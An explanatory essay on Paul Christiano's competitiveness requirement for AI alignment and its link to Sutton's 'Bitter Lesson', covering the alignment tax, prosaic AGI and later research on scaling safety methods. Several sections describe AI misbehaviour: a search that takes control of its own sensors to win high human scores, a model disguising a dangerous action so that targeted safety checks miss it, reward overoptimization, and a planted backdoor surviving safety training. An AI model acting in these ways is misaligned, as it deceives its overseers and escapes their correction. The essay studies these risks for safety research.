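# The competitiveness requirement for AI alignment and its roots in the bitter lesson

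## The competitiveness requirement and the bitter lesson

In AI safety research, the competitiveness requirement is the demand that a safety method work on whatever kind of AI proves most capable, and leave that AI nearly as cheap and capable as one built without regard for safety. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, set it out in blog posts in 2016 and 2017. He remarked that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy because anyone can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one has to sacrifice. A spreadsheet is safe but lacks nearly everything people want from advanced AI, whereas the requirement is that a safety method sacrifice very little.

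A pattern in the history of AI partly supports this. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. If he is right, a safety method that depends on hand-built knowledge is likely to be limited to weaker AI.

Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Locking a hostile AI in a secure box might protect people, but he would not count that as alignment, because the AI would still be trying to do something else.

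### Prosaic AI

In November 2016 Christiano considered the possibility that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The makers of this "prosaic AGI", as he called it, would run existing techniques with enough computing power and adjust the settings until the system could replicate human behaviour. He thought they would most likely use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning this kind of AI without waiting for a deeper theory of minds.

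Christiano worried that reinforcement learning needs a reward that somebody can calculate, and nobody knows how to calculate what people want. For example, an organisation run by software that learns to maximise its profit might sell cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also manipulate governments or extort its rivals if that were profitable. While such organisations are weak, the law can restrain them and the shareholders can collect the profits. But Christiano saw no ready way to make them represent even the shareholders' interests once they are much stronger than their owners and the police.

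He wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research, without claiming that people were certain to build it. He put the chance at more than 10%. He thought someone in 1990 who was forced to write down a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have placed 10–20% of their probability on the same cluster of techniques. Even if AGI came by another route, he expected it to use many of the same techniques and so share many of the same problems.

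Christiano also thought that researchers could start work before they knew the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on a design choice that nobody can yet foresee, and the most likely option has probability *p*. A researcher can bet on that option today and will be right with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If the most likely option has a probability of 25%, the speedup is at most fourfold. He added that the details most likely to be critical are large architectural decisions, which have comparatively few possible options.

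Some researchers thought the project was hopeless, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since before deep learning. They thought an aligned AI would probably require a far deeper understanding of intelligence, and that a world that reached AGI without one would be in great trouble. Christiano answered that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every way someone might solve the problem, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. If the pessimists were right, he still wanted strong evidence, because the world would then have to rely on coordination and would need to know that early on.

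The most capable systems today are large neural networks trained on data and by reinforcement learning. This is close to the case he described, whether or not this approach leads to AGI.

### Secure, competitive, scalable

In February 2017 Christiano listed three properties that he wanted from any alignment method.

A *secure* method works in the least convenient world, one in which nature behaves like an adversary. Developers of much ordinary software try it and find that it works well enough most of the time. Christiano thought this a bad way to do alignment research, because powerful AI might arrive during a period of rapid acceleration, with little room for trial and error, and because real attackers exist. He asked that an AI never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least as long as people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did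 not ask for good performance on every input, which no system can offer. He thought that observation alone could not establish this kind of security and that it would also take argument and analysis.

A *competitive* method produces an AI as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. Christiano spelled this out in three parts:

- The method needs no additional engineering for each domain. A separate hand-written rulebook for medicine, another for law and another for logistics would fail here.
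- The aligned AI needs little more data or computation than its rival. A scheme in which human experts check every step of every task would fail unless somebody found a way to make the checking cheap.
- The method does not force developers to use particular techniques or to avoid others. "Safe, provided that you never use reinforcement learning" fails this test even if it is true.

His reasons were partly about competition between developers and partly about intellectual honesty. He also gave a formal version of the test, in which the share of resources that goes to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful. The part about techniques is the most unusual of the three. Engineers normally accept that safety rules out some designs, and they don't consider a bridge code a failure for forbidding certain bridges.

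A *scalable* method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano's example of a method that fails to scale is giving an AI a slightly wrong reward function. A weak learner may behave acceptably, but a strong one finds the cases where the reward differs from what its designers intended. He concluded that scalability probably excludes any approach in which people write the reward function by hand, and he expected it to exclude approaches that need a hand-built starting model of human values. If a method breaks at each advance in learning, researchers must keep repairing it, and developers may have to choose between alignment and progress.

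Christiano acknowledged that these demands are severe and expected most research programmes to fall short of them. He preferred that people openly attack the strong versions rather than quietly accept milder ones. He granted that meeting all three might be impossible, in which case he wanted to understand exactly why, so that people could prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

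### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano measures competitiveness against an "unaligned benchmark," the AI that a developer indifferent to alignment could build. An aligned system should come close to matching it. The further it falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

In March 2018 he described one such benchmark concretely. Its developer trains three things in parallel:

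1. A generative model learns to predict what the AI will observe next, given everything it has done and observed so far.
2. A reward model learns from people. They look at sequences of actions together with the predicted observations, give each a score, and the model learns to predict the scores. People see the sequences that look most promising to the system.
3. A policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given point, improve by roughly the procedure of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A tree search looks ahead through many possible actions, using the generative model to simulate the world and the reward model to score the results. The policy then learns to predict the move that the search found best, and the value function learns to predict its score.

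Christiano thought this system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its networks were very powerful. He also thought it would be unsafe, for two reasons. First, the search looks for plans that people will score highly, and people score what appears on a screen. There are usually more ways to make the sensors show a good world than to make the world good, so a strong search will tend to find plans that control the sensors. Second, many different goals would produce good scores during training, and a policy or value network that has learned a wrong one may pursue it very competently once circumstances change.

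He aimed for a modified version that performs nearly as well as the benchmark and does nothing terrible. Working from a concrete design lets a critic ask exactly which part of it the safe version has lost. But the benchmark is a guess about what a careless developer would build, and such guesses go out of date. Today's leading systems grew out of language models and are not built around explicit tree search of this kind. Christiano kept several benchmarks in mind, and anyone who uses the idea now has to choose new ones.

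### The alignment tax

The gap between the aligned system and its rival is called the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, uses the term to cover extra developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. With no tax, an aligned AI performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. The spreadsheet is close to the maximum.

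*Alignment Tax* summarises Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. Companies and governments pay it when they accept the extra cost and hold back a system until it is aligned, either because each of them is willing or because they have found a way to coordinate. Researchers can reduce it by making the algorithms that developers already use easier to align, or by speeding up the development of algorithms that are easy to align from the start.

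The competitiveness requirement is a bet on reducing the alignment tax, and in its strict form it is mostly a bet on making existing algorithms easier to align. A researcher who instead promotes an alignable algorithm has to hope that it becomes the best one available. Otherwise, the method works only for developers who choose a weaker technique, which the third part of "competitive" rules out.

The size of a safety tax depends a good deal on how many actions it applies to. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which thorough safety treatment makes an action 100 times as expensive. Treating every action this way would make the system 100 times as expensive to run, which few customers would accept. Treating only one action in a thousand would raise the total cost of the thousand from 1,000 units to 1,099, a tax of about 10%.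 This saving depends on knowing in advance which action is dangerous, and an AI with aims of its own would have reason to make that action look ordinary.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" on 13 March 2019. He mainly argues, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods that take advantage of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

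Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the subject. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available. If the cost halved every two years, for example, the same money would buy almost three times as much computation after three years and 32 times as much after ten. Methods that can use the extra computation therefore overtake those that can't.

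Sutton's first case is chess. Most computer chess researchers had long pursued programs that used human understanding of the game's special structure, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search run on special hardware. In Sutton's account, these researchers had wanted methods based on human input to win and were disappointed. They objected that "brute force" might have won this time, but that it was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. Computer Go followed the same course some 20 years later, though there the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves.

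Speech recognition is a less famous example, but it fits Sutton's claim at least as well. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Many entrants used human knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the shape of the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen sequence of states and estimate the probability of each state and sound from data. These models used less knowledge of speech and much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistics and computation came to dominate language processing. Deep learning then took speech recognition further in the same direction, with even less human knowledge, more computation and very large training sets.

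Sutton sees a cycle in such cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning, the two kinds of method that he thinks can use any amount of it. The lesson is bitter because the losing approach is the one people preferred. Sutton says that human knowledge and computation need not conflict but tend to in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and elaborate hand-built methods are harder to scale.

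Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry. They should build in only general methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

Sutton's argument rests on four historical cases that he chose, and he does not look for exceptions. Computer vision supports his argument less clearly than the other three. Modern vision networks discarded hand-designed features but, as he notes, kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in an image. Some human knowledge therefore survived, in a very general form that does not prevent scaling. The essay does not mention safety, and other people drew the consequences for alignment.

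### The order of events

The competitiveness requirement predates Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson, so it could not have been deduced from it. Christiano's post on prosaic AI first appeared on 19 November 2016, and his post with the three demands on 6 February 2017. Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, began to republish these posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, on 29 October 2018. The post on prosaic AI came out again that November and the post with the three demands in January 2019, both still before Sutton's essay.

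Parts of the idea go back further. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, asked for solutions that would apply to machine learning systems much more capable than those of the time, and cited a 2015 text by Christiano. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, a post written by February 2017, Christiano asked for approaches that researchers could try on contemporary systems and that would keep working as AI improved. Other researchers also took up the demand about cost before Sutton wrote. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda published in November 2018, requires under the heading "economical" that training an aligned agent involve no drawbacks in cost or performance, so that nobody has an incentive to create an unaligned one.

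Christiano and Sutton read the history of AI in the same way. In the 2016 post, Christiano counts among the lessons of the previous 30 years that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that depend on understanding "how to think". More than two years later, Sutton wrote that systems modelled on "how we think we think" eventually lose out. The March 2018 benchmark reflects the same view, since it consists almost entirely of search and learning.

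They hold the view with different degrees of confidence, though. Sutton sees it as a pattern that has held for 70 years and that researchers keep refusing to accept. Christiano argued that a chance of more than 10% that scaled-up learning would lead to AGI was enough to make it the first case that alignment research should try to solve.

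## How the bitter lesson leads to the requirement

Sutton's claim gives a good reason for half of Christiano's requirement, although Christiano did not get the requirement from Sutton. In the steps below, a method "wins" if it produces the AI that people build once AI becomes very powerful.

1. General methods that exploit growing computation win against methods that build in human knowledge.
2. Safety researchers are few and cannot choose which method wins.
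3. A safety method tied to some other design will not apply to the AI that people build.

So a safety method has to work on whatever wins.

4. Developers will not accept a large handicap for the sake of safety.

So the alignment tax has to be small.

A researcher might find a reliable way to make expert systems safe by inspecting the rules they reason from, which human specialists write. If premise 1 is right, systems that learn from data will overtake expert systems, and she and her few colleagues can't prevent it. A trained network has no written rules to inspect, so powerful AI would arrive without a safety method. To be useful, her method would have to work on learned systems. This conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3 alone.

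But they put no limit on cost. A method that works on every neural network but makes each one 100 times as expensive to run would meet the requirement to work on whichever approach wins. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI might pay for such a method, but a dozen companies selling to the same customers probably would not. Sutton compares methods by how well they play chess or recognise speech, and he doesn't discuss what safety costs or how developers compete. The requirement that the tax be small therefore depends on premise 4, an economic claim that his essay doesn't make.

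In his 2016 post on prosaic AI, Christiano imagined everyone agreeing to deploy only AI that is handicapped enough for people to control. Any party could gain by handicapping its AI less than agreed, and a few defectors with very powerful systems might quickly overtake the honest majority. A handicap can limit what people use AI for, as well as adding expense. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. The history of algorithms reveals little about how large a handicap developers would accept, so that has to be judged from evidence about races and markets.

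Christiano's formal test for a "small" alignment tax was that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems grow. Suppose the extra resources needed for alignment equal the square root of those the system uses. A system using 100 units then needs 10 more, a tax of 10%, while one using a million needs 1,000 more, a tax of 0.1%. If the extra resources instead grow in proportion to the system, the tax stays at 10%. Christiano guessed that the extra resources would grow more slowly than the system but called both outcomes plausible.

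### How firm the premises are

Sutton's lesson is about the long run. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objected that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and that something else may win in the meantime. His example is Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which concerned the value of a rook on a file blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, was critically important in the second game of the match. Nielsen counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expertise. He guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that in 1997 it would have trounced a program built on AlphaZero's approach.

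Powerful AI could therefore arrive while a hybrid is the leading design. The researcher with the safe expert system would then need a method that works on the hybrid. Premises 2 and 3 alone make her work useless if anyone else's design wins. Premise 1 matters because it removes the hope that the people who understand intelligence best will also build the best AI and can then choose a safe design for it.

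Premise 1 is also narrower than it sounds, because the bitter lesson counts only against building knowledge of a particular domain into a system. *Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes this from engineering that makes better use of computation in general. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took plenty of human ingenuity but contains no particular facts about language. A safety researcher could in principle contribute something equally general, and premise 1 gives no reason to think it would be outperformed.

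Premise 2 rests mostly on how few safety researchers there are. Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 MIRI agenda, pointed out that they are a small percentage of AI researchers, so one should expect them to find it hard to advance capabilities. If so, an aligned AI will be badly uncompetitive unless it uses the most effective technology available. A project that put safety first would also have fewer designs to choose from, because it would have to reject any that it could not make safe. Premise 2 is therefore a reason to cut the alignment tax by making existing algorithms easier to align. The premise is weaker for safety researchers inside the leading companies, because they may have some say over the design.

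Christiano has qualified premise 3. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), an interviewer asked how he would feel about his approach if AGI came from something other than today's techniques. He answered that his solution might be totally useless, or might share subproblems with the solution people needed. He thought that aligning expert systems would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. On this view, the researcher's method would not apply to the winner, but some of what she learned might.

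Christiano's own proposal, iterated amplification, shows how much an alignment method can depend on a particular AI design. A person working with AI assistants makes better judgements than the person would alone. A new AI then learns to do as well as that group, and the cycle repeats with the new AI as the assistant. He normally imagined the learning step as ordinary machine learning, with a reward set by the group. He suggested that the scheme might also work with an AI that simply wanted to earn money, because an overseer could check random samples of its work and pay it accordingly. But he said that he mostly thought about the learning case.

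### Taylor's account of the dispute with MIRI

In early 2017 Taylor described the long disagreement between Christiano and MIRI as being about whether to work on "messy" AGI, the kind that gradient descent or brute-force search might find, or to develop "principled" AGI from a theory of reasoning comparable to Bayesian probability theory. She used "MIRI" as shorthand for the combined views of three of its researchers.

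Both sides thought that a highly intelligent AI can have a silly goal, that by default it will gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure tends to lead to another.

MIRI's researchers believed that something that looks messy often has simple principles behind it, which people can find by asking what algorithm would produce it. Taylor's example is minimax, which chooses the move that leaves you best off if your opponent replies as well as possible. Someone could have discovered it by studying how people think when they play games. If an AI approximates such an idealised algorithm, its designers can explain an action by saying that an idealised person would have done the same for the same reason. MIRI's researchers found it hard to see what other kind of explanation could justify calling an AI aligned. If the designers instead train a neural network to predict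 mathematical results, they get predictions but no answer to the problem of how to reason about unproven mathematics.

Christiano thought good reasoning might be as messy as biology, which has a few large patterns, such as evolution, but is hard to capture in simple rules. Taylor offered the history of AI as evidence for this view. Researchers had often tried to formalise how people think, but this had not always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that AI usually does best when it learns its rules of reasoning. This claim is close to premise 1.

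Sutton's view that the contents of minds are too complex to write down is only partly an argument against MIRI's approach. MIRI's researchers wanted principles of reasoning, and Sutton approved of building in general methods of discovery. A good theory of learning and planning might well count as such a method. His lesson does count against MIRI's approach if hand-derived principles give a weaker AI than training does, and his four cases are some evidence that they would.

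MIRI also had less need to match every rival. Christiano told AI Impacts that he cared more about competitiveness than MIRI did, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. The example was an AI that copies a strawberry without messing anything else up too badly, and competitiveness hardly applies to such an AI. Taylor understood Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to think that success would come from an aligned project with a substantial head start, which it might get from very fast improvement, more principled algorithms or better coordination. Premise 2 doesn't hold under that plan, because the safety researchers would build the winning AI themselves.

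Christiano was no more hopeful about MIRI's plan than MIRI was about his. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, his February 2017 post with the three demands, he listed ways to make an AI behave acceptably in situations unlike its training. One was to understand the model's structure well enough to be confident that it would generalise correctly, which he identified as MIRI's approach. He thought that finding a secure, competitive and scalable solution of this kind was almost hopeless.

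### Turning any capability into an aligned one

Taylor summed up Christiano's aim as turning arbitrary AI capabilities into equally powerful aligned ones, and gave a procedure for it. Researchers start with an unaligned AI that somebody could build and that they expect to be competent. It must be competent for some reason. They should then either build an aligned AI that is competent for the same reason, or find a fundamental obstruction, meaning a clear reason why nobody can.

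Her example is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect a score for the network's performance, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. The score, such as the share of programming problems solved, is a measurable proxy for the competence the developer wants. So X here is "gradient descent finds weights that do well on a proxy for competence".

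The aligned counterpart should get its abilities the same way, from gradient descent finding weights that do well on a proxy, but the proxy should measure both competence and alignment. For the programming system, the new score might combine the share of problems solved with people's ratings of whether the program does what they asked and hides nothing from them. If a rival improves by using a larger network or ten times the computation, the aligned system can do the same, whereas a system that gets its abilities from hand-written rules can't.

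Developers of language models now routinely train on human feedback, which follows this pattern closely. The difficulty is in the added part of the score, where both dangers of Christiano's unaligned benchmark return. A better score could help when people approve of something that only looks good, but it may not help when a network has learned a wrong goal and still does well in training.

Taylor borrowed an example of an obstruction from statistics. If a model learns to predict one quantity from another, and later cases come from the same source as its training cases, statisticians can guarantee how well it will do. They can't if the later cases are clearly different, because the training data doesn't show whether the model will still work on them, and more effort on the same data doesn't help. In Christiano's experience, most technical problems turn out to be either tractable or impossible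 for a good reason like this one, so he wanted researchers to alternate between proposing solutions and looking for such reasons.

Christiano saw a possible obstacle to his own aim. A translation program could learn to predict how highly people would rate a translation, then search for the text with the highest predicted rating. Its power comes from searching against a model of human judgement, so an aligned version would need the same search. But a strong search can find text that the modelled person would rate highly for bad reasons. He said that this case might be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

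### A claim about every AI

Taylor thought that if Christiano's approach failed, the likely cause would be what she called a universal quantifier, the logical term for "every". Christiano wanted an aligned counterpart for *every* capable design that somebody might build, whereas MIRI needed only one AI design that is both aligned and good enough. A single powerful design without an aligned counterpart would therefore refute Christiano's claim.

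Suppose there are ten promising ways to build powerful AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of having a competitive aligned counterpart. The chance that all ten have one is 0.9^10, or about 35%, while the chance that at least one does is practically 100%.

People who call the aim impossible face the same difficulty, as Christiano told them in 2016, so neither side can settle the question with a few examples. In 2019 he told AI Impacts there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, with no extra engineering. He thought MIRI put the chance near zero.

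In practice, Christiano aimed for less than the full claim. When Wei Dai, a critic of both camps, pressed him on whether any single transformation could align every AI, he said that he wanted a recipe for each research programme. The recipe would turn the programme's hardware, networks and training algorithms into an aligned AI that competes with whatever the programme itself produces. He suspected that this was possible for some programmes and impossible for others. He planned to get one technique working, then another, then the two combined, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to deploy. Researchers who follow this plan still have to guess which techniques will win.

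Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about the approach and pessimistic about the alternatives, though she wanted others to pursue different approaches in parallel. She expected failure to be informative. If researchers kept finding that the aligned version of each algorithm was weaker because it left out some source of power, and had good reason to think this would always happen, they would have something close to an obstruction. They would know which part of the demand to relax and could show others why safe AI needs coordination.

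### Why hold to such a strict standard

Christiano had two further arguments for competitiveness, and neither depends on premise 4. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* he argued that it is easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall short. If someone in 2017 had proposed a safety method that forbids reinforcement learning, anyone could have seen that it was not competitive in general. But to say whether the ban would reduce an AI's usefulness by 2% or 90%, they would have had to foresee how people would build AI a decade later, when reinforcement learning is part of how developers train the leading systems. Christiano thought that people facing this kind of uncertainty tend to say that a method will probably be OK and turn out to be too optimistic, a mistake that a strict standard makes harder.

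The standard is a discipline for researchers, whatever loss of efficiency developers will tolerate. Researchers have good reason to aim for no loss, but that doesn't justify discarding every method that falls short. A ban whose effect is unknown may barely reduce efficiency, and a rule that rejects every restriction treats a 2% loss like a 90% one. Christiano himself expected that society would be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency. He wanted the loss to be small because a larger one makes coordination harder.

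He also argued that a method that works across every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work on techniques they can't. A method that succeeds with image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models has passed more kinds of test than one that has succeeded only with language models. This argument is reasonable, but Taylor's statistical obstruction limits it. The foreseeable techniques are like the training cases and the unforeseen one is like a later case from a different source, so nobody can guarantee that the method will still work. The argument is strongest when the known techniques differ a lot from each other.

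### The cost of not knowing the details

If safety researchers can neither choose the winning AI design nor clearly foresee it, they might do better to wait. Christiano answered that knowing the right design in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

Suppose six possible designs have probabilities of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of being the right one, and that work on a wrong design is useless. A researcher with 100 hours who knew the right design would get 100 useful hours. One who spent them all on the most likely design would get 25 on average. Knowing the right design therefore multiplies the expected useful hours by four, or by less if work on a wrong design still teaches something.

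A reader asked whether the bound should use the *least* likely option. If a group divides its hours in proportion to the probabilities and one of the 10% designs wins, only 10 of its 100 hours were useful, so knowing the winner in advance would have multiplied its useful hours by ten. Christiano replied that he meant the average value of the first unit of effort, which should go to the likeliest option, and agreed that an unlucky bet could do far worse. Dividing the hours also lowers the average, to 18.5 useful hours in this example, but it ensures that some of the work is useful whichever design wins. A field with many researchers would probably accept the lower average, because each additional person on the same option adds less.

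The bound depends on having a decent list of options. If no option anyone can name has more than a 5% chance, the factor rises to 20. The bound is reassuring only if Christiano was right that the critical choices have few options.

Christiano had a reason to accept a loss of this size. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it would if AI arrived later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If early arrival has only a 20% probability, its weight is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for later arrival. About 70% of the value of the work is then in the early case, where he thought prosaic AGI was much more likely.

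The transformer appeared the year after Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. His definition allows for this sort of improvement, since the transformer is a general mechanism for learning patterns and not a new theory of how intelligence works. According to *Scaling*, OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and DeepMind's safety team were among those who thought by 2022 or 2023 that scaling up such systems could be enough for transformative AI. Within about seven years, people at several leading developers had come to expect what Christiano had to defend as a possibility worth taking seriously.

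Sceptics replied that developers would run out of high-quality public text, on one estimate between 2026 and 2032, and that large networks only recombine stored patterns. The most capable systems have kept improving since then, though people still dispute whether this route leads to AGI. Today's estimate of the probability that AGI will be prosaic should be well above 10%, which also means that less expected value is lost by betting on it early. Knowing in advance that AGI would be prosaic would multiply the expected value of early work by up to ten if the probability were 10%, but by at most two if it were 50%.

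## Other conclusions for safety research drawn from the bitter lesson

People have drawn other conclusions about safety from Sutton's essay besides the competitiveness requirement. Some want safety methods that improve with more computation. Others want researchers to avoid problems that larger models will solve anyway. The most pessimistic conclusion is that alignment techniques designed by people will lose to scaled-up optimisation, as hand-written chess knowledge did. Each of these conclusions conflicts in some way with the competitiveness requirement.

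### Turning computation into safety

*The Sweet Lesson*, an online post, argues that if methods that exploit computation win, then solutions to AI safety should exploit it too. A developer with ten times the computation should be able to use it to build a safer system.

In debate, one of the post's examples, two AI assistants argue about a question in front of a judge. If one claims that a bridge design is sound, the other can attack the load calculation, then one step of that calculation, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. Longer, deeper debates use more computation and should give people more confidence that they are rewarding honesty.

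Another example is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons through written safety policies before it answers. In a sample from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, a user encoded a request for untraceable ways to pay for an adult website. The model o1 decoded the message, recognised the trick, went through the relevant policies and refused. This reasoning takes computation every time the model answers, and more reasoning can make the answer safer.

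*The Sweet Lesson* adds the condition that the procedure must be safe in its ideal limit. Researchers should ask what a method would produce with unlimited computation and data, and whether they would want that. In a debate between perfect players, the honest one ought to win. But a dishonest player may hide a flaw among so many steps that nobody can find it, and researchers have designed new forms of debate to get around this problem. The worry with deliberative alignment is that the model learns shallow rules of thumb that look like following the policy. The post draws on a talk by Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, for the idea that theory should work out the limit and experiments should check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

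Without this condition, more computation can make things worse. When developers keep training an AI to score well on a reward model, the predicted score continues to rise, but the true quality eventually falls. A reader of the post cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found that the two diverged less when the reward model was larger and the AI stayed the same size.

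In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the same effect, using a "gold" reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised against the small models. One formula relating quality to the amount of optimisation accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In their account, the small model's accuracy depends on how much preference data it learned from, so a developer needs data as well as computation. Because the gold model replaces human judges, the experiment can't show what happens when the judges themselves are wrong.

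OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists a similar principle, "methods that scale", meaning safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, such as AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws in a model's work. It also proposes using computation directly for alignment, for instance by keeping the reward model strong relative to the model in training. OpenAI conceded that nobody has yet proven that greater intelligence will help to align superintelligence, and that safety is often harder to measure than mathematical skill, and so harder to optimise. In 2026 OpenAI added that smarter models face situations less and less like their training, where they can fail to apply the values they learned.

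A safety method that improves as the model improves fits the competitiveness requirement very well, because the developer was paying for a better model anyway, but one that improves as the developer spends more on safety may not. For example, if a debate uses nine times as much computation as the answer it checks, producing and checking the answer takes ten times as much computation as producing it alone, even if longer debates are reliably safer. A method can also meet the requirement without scaling with computation. If the same few thousand training examples fixed a fault in models of every size, more computation would not improve safety, but the alignment tax would be close to zero.

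### How the effort grows with the model

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tried to measure, for one kind of failure at a time, whether alignment takes a shrinking share of resources, as Christiano's formal test requires. Canale assumes that the effort needed to reach a fixed safety standard grows as *N*^α, where *N* is the size of the AI. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the AI, so its share of resources shrinks. If α is above 1, the share grows until alignment uses all the resources.

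Canale first reanalysed public data on classifiers of different sizes that researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is model size. At that rate, a model 1,000 times as large needs about 63 times the computation, or about a sixteenth as much relative to its size. Canale then trained open Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05), while the effort needed to correct risky attitudes grew as *N*^0.48. The estimated exponent for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether the true value was below 1.

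Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, which made them behave badly when they saw a hidden trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, removing the backdoor took only 128 to 256 examples. When the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes, so the effort needed to remove it couldn't be measured at those sizes.

These results come from a single-author preprint that used one training method per failure and simple two-choice questions. The growth rates also rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale also proved that experiments on small models tend to give results that are too optimistic when several kinds of failure add up. Suppose that on a small model, correcting jailbreaks takes 10 units of effort, growing as *N*^0.5, while correcting deception takes 0.1 units, growing as *N*^1.2. Someone who studied only this model would hardly notice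 deception, but on a model 10,000 times as large, jailbreaks take 1,000 units and deception about 6,300.

### Automated alignment researchers

The most direct way to use computation to improve safety is to have AI do the alignment research. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) states OpenAI's goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a modest version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

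The agents worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small open model. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator returned a score. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

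The score combined three to five benchmarks for the failure and was zero if any of them didn't improve. The rules forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark unknown to the agents. The selected methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Anthropic's *Automated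 researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. Still, the agents won the way Sutton would expect, through search. They tried many things and kept what scored well. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help, since 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without had similar results.

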